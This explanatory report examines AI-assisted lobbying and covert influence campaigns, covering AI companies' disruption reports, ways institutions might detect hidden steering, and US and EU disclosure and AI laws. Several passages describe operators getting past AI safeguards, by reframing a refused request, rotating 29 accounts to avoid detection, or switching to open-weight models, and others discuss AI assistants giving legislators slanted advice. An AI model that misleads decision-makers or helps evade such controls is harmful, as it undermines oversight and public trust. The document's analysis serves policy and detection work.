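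A small clue can also lead investigators to a much larger operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how some AI-written posts led to a supposed think tank that ranked countries by "sovereignty" and favoured Russia. OpenAI checked 36 of the articles the site associated with its experts and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. OpenAI's models had not written the site's articles, so a search for text from those models would have missed most of the operation.

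Outreach that looks ordinary is harder to judge. OpenAI's February report describes accounts whose users, probably in China, drafted emails inviting state-level US officials to paid consultations. Some of the requests resembled normal recruitment. OpenAI was suspicious because of the use of a fake company, but couldn't tell whether anyone had sent the emails. Lawful lobbyists also research officials and draft flattering invitations, so such a request alone may not be evidence of wrongdoing.

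A refusal doesn't necessarily stop a campaign. ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan an operation against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister soon afterwards. Weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same operation. The user also described teams running open-weight models on their own computers, where no AI company can read the prompts. In Bangladesh, a fake-news producer rotated through 29 Claude accounts to avoid limits and detection.

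The companies' reports are good evidence that particular operations existed, but they don't show how many operations the companies missed or how many innocent customers they banned. The companies also choose which cases to publish, and OpenAI's June report was about attacks on data centres and on OpenAI itself.

Both companies rate impact on the Breakout Scale, which mainly measures how far material spreads across platforms and audiences. Anthropic rated the operation linked to the UAE three out of six, and said a higher rating would need evidence of broad public attention or an effect on policy. A private briefing that changed one committee chair's mind could therefore get a very low rating, unless someone could prove it changed the decision.

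### Records inside the institution

An institution can see evidence that outsiders can't, but often only in pieces. In the car emissions example, a shared log of meetings and the documents each person received would show the Greek and Danish delegations that the adviser had made a different case to each. In the merger example, a similar log would reveal the start of a persuasion cascade by showing that only the finance director had received the report.

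A log contains only what people enter, and informal conversations are easy to leave out. Members may also have good reasons to speak privately with a constituent or a whistleblower. Staff could record the client, date and subject of a meeting without publishing everything people said.

Institutions can also record who drafted each clause and compare the final text with every submission. Software can help with the comparison. Van Mulders and colleagues used it to trace simulated coalition agreements back to party manifestos. A close match shows where the wording came from, but not why members accepted it. The method misses a lobbyist who persuades a member to write the clause in her own words. It also misses anyone who keeps a clause out or blocks a bill in committee, because that leaves no text to trace.

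If members rely on an AI assistant, staff can put the same question to several systems and look for facts that only some of them mention. This works best if the systems make unrelated mistakes. Suppose three assistants each give slanted advice 10% of the time. If the causes are unrelated, all three will be slanted in one case in 1,000, but if they share a cause, that could happen in as many as one case in ten.

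Agreement between assistants from different companies may have shared causes. When Desai and colleagues asked different models to explain their verdicts on a text, the models largely cited the same evidence and read it the same way. Models also usually mistook the writing of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, for Claude's. Desai and colleagues suggest this may be because some developers train their models on other models' output. Two such assistants may therefore be less independent than they look, and they would also share any slant in the documents that staff give them.

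Staff can test a single assistant for bias by changing only who benefits. They could give it 100 proposals twice, presented once as the carmakers' idea and once as an environmental group's. Suppose its recommendation changes in 21 cases and favours the carmakers in 17 of them. An unbiased assistant would produce a split at least that uneven, in either direction, less than 1% of the time. But the test could miss a bias that appears only with a particular company's name or on one subject. It would also miss an assistant that always leaves out the same inconvenient fact, so someone has to compare its summaries with the original documents.

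### Accurate messages to the right people

Suppose that in the earlier example, where a committee opposes a bill by seven to four, a lobbyist's model identifies two persuadable opponents. Under her own name, the lobbyist sends the first an accurate briefing about a factory in his district. He changes his mind and, without any prompting, tells the second, who trusts his judgement. She changes her mind too, and the bill passes by six votes to five. The lobbyist never contacted the second opponent, but the model had predicted that the first would talk to her.

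None of the methods for finding fake or coordinated messages would reveal the lobbyist's plan, because the sender is real, the briefing is true, and one message can't form a suspicious pattern. A detector might flag the briefing if AI wrote it, but that wouldn't show why the lobbyist chose this member. An AI company might see the whole plan if the lobbyist used its model, but the plan contains none of the fake identities or false claims that would normally lead the company to intervene.

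A committee's records offer the best chance of detecting hidden steering. Suppose a lobbyist uses software to choose which member to meet, and that member and a second one both change sides. A complete log would show the first member's meeting and the document he received, and the vote would show both changes. But the second member's log would be empty, and the first meeting might be one of hundreds that month. Somebody would have to ask both members what changed their minds. Even then, the answers wouldn't show that software had chosen the first member, because an experienced lobbyist could have made the same choice from memory.

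Good targeting also makes steering harder to notice. The campaign against the gas-heater rules sent so many emails that the air district's staff became suspicious, while this lobbyist needed only one briefing. Without a leak, an institution probably can't detect this kind of steering reliably. It can still reduce the lobbyist's advantage by sending every briefing to all members and giving opponents time to reply before the vote. The second member would then see both the factory figures and the opponents' reply.

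## What disclosure laws, AI laws and company rules would reveal

A detector may find nothing when a lobbyist gives accurate information to a well-chosen legislator, but the law could still require someone to disclose the plan. An invented case makes the rules easier to compare. On 10 January, a carmaker pays a consultancy $60,000 to help defeat an emissions bill that comes to a vote in mid-March. The consultancy's AI model picks 12 undecided legislators, puts them in order and drafts an accurate message for each. Consultants then deliver the messages under the consultancy's name.

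None of the main US or EU rules would make the consultancy publish the ranked list. Lobbying registers would usually show who paid and roughly how much. European data protection law comes closest to exposing the map, though only the people on it could use that law to see it.

### Lobbying registers

The US Lobbying Disclosure Act covers paid lobbying of Congress and senior federal officials. According to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), a firm must register for a client if it expects that client to pay it more than $3,500 a quarter for lobbying and it employs at least one lobbyist. A lobbyist is someone who makes more than one contact with officials or their staff and spends at least 20% of her time for the client on lobbying over any three months.

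The consultancy would have 45 days to register, so the public could learn the client's name by late February. Its first activity report would be due on 20 April, a month after the vote. That report would list the bill, the lobbyists' names, the fee to the nearest $10,000 and which houses of Congress the lobbyists contacted, but it would not name the 12 legislators.

The Act counts planning and research as lobbying if they support later contacts. In one of the guidance's examples, a company hires one firm to help write a lobbying plan and another to place adverts urging citizens to contact their representatives. The company must include the cost of the plan in its total lobbying expenses, but not the cost of the adverts. The cost of an AI model that helped write the plan would presumably be included in the same total and not shown separately. Some states have broader rules on adverts. Hawaii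 counts asking people to contact their legislators as lobbying, according to the Hawaii State Ethics Commission's *Lobbyist Registration & Expenditure Reporting* (2026).

Gathering data for the model could also go largely unreported. In one example from the guidance, graduates read prepared questions to congressional staff and record the answers, and these conversations do not count as lobbying contacts. Bueno de Mesquita's interviews with experts would look much the same.

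AI could even reduce disclosure by bringing lobbyists below the thresholds. For example, a law firm employee might work 400 hours for a client in three months, including 30 hours contacting legislators and 70 hours preparing. Lobbying takes 25% of her time, so she counts as a lobbyist. If AI cuts her preparation to 20 hours, lobbying takes 50 of 350 hours, or 14%, and she no longer counts as one. If nobody else at the firm qualifies, the firm doesn't have to register for that client, however much it charges.

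The income threshold has a similar weakness because it applies to each client separately. If AI allowed a firm to serve 100 clients for $3,000 a quarter each, the firm could earn $1.2 million a year without registering for any of them.

The Act doesn't cover unpaid work, so a volunteer who used AI to choose the same 12 legislators and write to them would not have to register. The Act also defines a lobbyist as an individual, so an AI agent that emails legislators isn't a lobbyist, and its running time presumably doesn't count towards anybody's 20% threshold.

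If a legislator asks during a meeting or phone call, the lobbyist must say who her client is and whether she is registered. She doesn't have to say why she chose that legislator. Twice a year, registered firms and lobbyists must list their political contributions, including any federal candidate to whom they gave $200 or more in total. If the consultants had donated to some of the 12, those legislators' names would appear by 30 July.

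The Foreign Agents Registration Act would reveal much more if the client were a foreign government. It covers political work done at a foreign principal's request, whether or not anyone is paid. An agent must register within ten days of agreeing to act, then report every six months on its contacts with officials, including their dates. A reader could use those dates to reconstruct the order of the meetings. The agent must also file any material meant for two or more people within 48 hours of sending it. A message written for a single legislator may fall outside that rule, so an agent who sent 12 legislators individually tailored emails could have less to file than one who sent them all the same leaflet. A consultancy working for a foreign carmaker could usually register under the weaker Lobbying Disclosure Act instead, unless a foreign government was the main beneficiary.

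In the European Union, lobbyists join the Transparency Register to gain access to the institutions, for example to meet a commissioner. They disclose their clients, the laws they want to influence and a range for what each client paid. Members of the European Parliament share the burden of disclosure because they must publish their scheduled meetings with lobbyists, but emails and chance conversations don't appear.

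| What the public could learn | Lobbying Disclosure Act | Foreign Agents Registration Act | EU Transparency Register and meeting lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names of the 12 | No | Yes | Those who held scheduled meetings |
| Order of approach | No | Yes, from the dates | Partly, from the dates |
| Messages | No | Material meant for two or more people | No |
| Use of an AI model | No | Perhaps, as a payment to a supplier | No |

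### The file on each legislator

The real case closest to the invented one didn't involve AI. In 2013 the agricultural company Monsanto hired the public relations firm Fleishman-Hillard, which built a file on more than 200 people involved in the European debate over the weedkiller glyphosate. BDK Advokati's *CNIL refuses to let Monsanto off the hook* reports that the file scored politicians, journalists, scientists and others from 1 to 5 for influence, credibility and support for Monsanto. In stakeholder-model terms, the file scored clout and position but not salience.

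In July 2021 the French data protection authority, CNIL, fined Monsanto €400,000, mainly because it had not told these people about the file. Monsanto argued that the information was public, that they could have expected to be in such a file and that it had never used the file. CNIL rejected all three as excuses for not telling them. It also held Monsanto responsible even though Fleishman-Hillard had supplied the method. A carmaker therefore couldn't count on avoiding the duty to tell people by blaming its consultancy or an AI supplier.

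Keeping such a file is not illegal in itself, as Enforcement Tracker's case summary notes. According to the International Business Times, CNIL said that lobbyists should list only people who could "reasonably expect" to be listed because of their public standing or line of work. Legislators would easily meet that test.

If the 12 legislators were in the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would normally require whoever was responsible for the file to tell each of them about it within a month, or in the first message to her if that came sooner. Each could then ask for a copy of her data, which should usually include her scores. She could learn all this before the vote, but she would not learn who the other 11 were or where she came in the order, and the public would learn nothing.

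In practice, the notice may be easy to miss. CL Corporate Affairs Consulting, a French lobbying firm, lists stakeholder mapping among the purposes in its privacy notice. According to the notice, the firm collects people's positions, interests and career histories, and may archive them for up to six years after a project. The firm links to the notice from its website and its employees' email signatures. A busy legislator is unlikely to click on a link below a lobbyist's name, and even less likely to send a formal request for her scores.

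The GDPR gives political opinions extra protection. One exception covers opinions that people have clearly made public, such as a legislator's past votes. It is less clear whether the exception covers an AI model's guess about how an undecided legislator will vote, because she hasn't announced a view. A firm could argue that the guess rests entirely on public facts, while a regulator could reply that the inference itself is new and sensitive.

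Enforcement can also come late, as it did in the Monsanto case. People on the list learned about it only in 2019, after journalists had exposed it and three years after the data processing began. The European Commission had already renewed glyphosate's approval in 2017. The United States has no general federal law that would have required even this late notice.

### The EU AI Act

*Article 5* of the AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the system also seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban has applied since February 2025 to both the companies that supply such systems and those that use them.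 Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

The carmaker's campaign would almost certainly be legal under this ban, because its messages are accurate and openly come from the consultancy. If the AI system instead invented angry constituents, the deception would be clear, but a regulator would still have to show significant harm. *Recital 29*, the official explanation of the ban, mentions harm to physical health, psychological health and financial interests. A legislator misled by the messages would suffer none of these directly. The ban also covers harm to other people, so a regulator could point to residents who would breathe dirtier air. The regulator would then have to show that the fake messages changed a legislator's vote, that this vote changed the result, and that the result harmed people's health.

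The Act's high-risk category for elections doesn't cover a legislator's vote on a bill. It applies to systems meant to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people behave "in the exercise of their vote in elections or referenda". The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) interpret this as influence on the electorate's choice or turnout. They explicitly exclude systems that monitor which bills and amendments elected officials submit.

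The consultancy's model would also fail a second test, which requires that people be directly exposed to a system's output. Only the consultants see the ranking. The legislators read the messages, but an AI draft that a consultant checks and sends would probably not count as direct exposure, because the draft guidelines exclude the similar case of AI that drafts campaign material for a political party to review and deliver.

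Two variations come closer to being covered. An AI chatbot might try to persuade members of a parliament that elects a president or prime minister. The draft guidelines don't discuss such votes, though their emphasis on the electorate suggests that the category is about the public. The consultancy might also use AI to target adverts at voters in the 12 districts. Adverts urging people to vote a legislator out would be covered, but adverts asking them to phone her about the emissions bill probably would not.

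The European Partnership for Democracy, which campaigns on election integrity, recommends in *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026) broadening the category to include software that analyses voters if the results feed directly into efforts to influence them. The broader category would still exclude maps of legislators. To include them, the EU would have to cover votes inside parliaments and drop the requirement that people be directly exposed to the output.

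These rules are also not yet in force. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026. The changes delay key obligations and add new prohibitions, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The Slovenian regulator AKOS says the high-risk rules for uses such as elections will now apply from 2 December 2027. The new prohibitions, which apply from 2 December 2026, concern sexual images and don't affect lobbying. EPD expects the final guidelines by the end of 2026. If the consultancy's model were high-risk, its supplier would have to assess risks, keep technical documents and register the product, but would still not have to publish a customer's targets.

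The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, is the part of EU policy that best fits the invented case. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess four specified risks from their most advanced models, including harmful manipulation. The code's description of this risk includes personalised targeting of high-stakes decision-makers, who could easily be legislators. The developer reports its assessment to the EU's AI Office. This might lead it to build better safeguards, but the report wouldn't show which 12 people a consultancy chose last January, because it covers only what a model could do.

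### Shareholders, directors and negotiators

If the 12 targets were shareholders in a US company instead of legislators, the consultancy would face securities rules on proxy solicitation (trying to influence how shareholders vote). An outsider who approaches no more than ten shareholders is exempt from most of these rules, so the number of targets the model recommended could determine whether the campaign became public.

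An investor that argues for a position but doesn't ask to cast other shareholders' votes can often use another exemption. If it owns more than $5 million of the company's shares, it must file its written arguments with the Securities and Exchange Commission within three days of sending them. In a full contest for board seats, the challenger must disclose who is taking part, how they will approach shareholders and the expected cost. It must also file any written material on the merits that it gives to the people who call shareholders for it. The challenger would therefore have to make AI-written talking points for each fund public by the day the callers received them, but not a list that only names whom to call.

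Shareholders who together own more than 5% and agree to vote together must generally report as a group. If a consultancy persuades twelve funds one by one to vote the same way, the funds have made no agreement with each other, so they would usually have nothing to report.

These rules don't apply when directors vote in a board meeting. A director generally has to tell the board about a personal interest in a deal, but not which colleagues she plans to win over first. If she fed their confidential remarks into a consultant's model, she could breach her duty of confidentiality. Parties to a private negotiation can also keep their strategy secret, though a confidentiality agreement may forbid them from uploading the other side's documents to an AI service. Under a narrow exception in US labour law, an employer who tells a union that it cannot afford a pay rise may have to back up the claim with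 financial records.

### What AI companies prohibit and track

AI companies' own rules differ more than the laws do. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit lobbying, political campaigning and election interference. Taken literally, the lobbying ban covers the carmaker's campaign, even though every message is honest. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 dropped a broad ban on lobbying content but kept narrower bans on deception, disrupting democratic processes and targeting voters. It would probably allow the carmaker's campaign, but not a version with invented constituents. Google's policy of December 2024 prohibits misleading claims about democratic processes and monitoring people without their consent, but doesn't mention lobbying.

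If OpenAI noticed that the consultancy's prompts broke its terms, it could close the account, but those terms give the 12 legislators no right to be told. The consultancy could then switch to another company's model or run an open-weight one on its own computers. A total ban on lobbying is also hard to enforce fairly, because a request to summarise a legislator's voting record looks the same whether it comes from a lobbyist, a journalist or a student.

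The companies' safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test for, disagree about manipulation too:

| Framework | Treatment of manipulation |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Added a threshold for models that could greatly change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk and left it to usage rules and investigations |
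| Anthropic, 2025 | No threshold for manipulation |

OpenAI's choice is easier to defend if the main danger is a customer running a dishonest campaign, since usage rules address that directly. DeepMind's choice makes more sense if a future model could be so persuasive that even a well-policed service would be dangerous. But a persuasion test might be little help in judging the carmaker's campaign, because the consultancy's advantage comes from knowing whom to approach, and a model could be excellent at that while writing ordinary letters.

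### The case against more disclosure

The most obvious reform would be to make lobbyists publish the names of the people they contact, and perhaps their plans. There are serious objections to this, starting with the rights to speak and to petition the government. In *United States v. Harriss* (1954), the US Supreme Court upheld an earlier lobbying law, but only by interpreting it narrowly to cover direct contact with Congress. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the court protected a woman who handed out anonymous leaflets against a school tax. A rule requiring campaigners to publish their strategy would probably be much harder to defend in court than one requiring disclosure only of who paid whom to meet a legislator.

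That is a good reason to require disclosure of contacts rather than plans. A list of meetings would show that the consultancy had approached 12 members, and in what order, but not the scores or the reasons. It would omit anyone the model predicted a colleague would persuade.

Small groups would feel the burden most. A carmaker can pay someone to fill in forms, but a tenants' association run by two volunteers may decide that writing to legislators isn't worth the risk of a fine. AI could help such groups find the right committee and write a competent briefing, the wider access Struić hopes for. A rule triggered by the use of AI would be especially unfair to them, because the volunteers would have to report their software while a lobbyist with 30 years' experience could choose the same 12 people from memory without having to report anything.

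Thresholds based on money can spare volunteers from registering, as they already do under the US law. But the threshold should count a firm's lobbying income from all its clients together, or a firm selling cheap AI services to many clients could grow large without registering. Another option is to require legislators to make the disclosures, as the European Parliament does with meetings. Legislators have staff to do this, and a tenants' association would have no forms to fill in. The rule would need an exception for whistleblowers and for constituents with private problems, and some lobbyists would try to use that exception.

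The timing of disclosure is harder to settle. If legislators published each contact within a day, the carmaker's opponents could see which 12 members it considered undecided and approach them too. The carmaker might reasonably call it unfair that its rivals got for free the research it had paid for. But the best argument for prompt disclosure is that the 12 members would hear the other side while they could still change their votes. A report that arrives on 20 April protects the carmaker's research but is too late to help members who voted in March.
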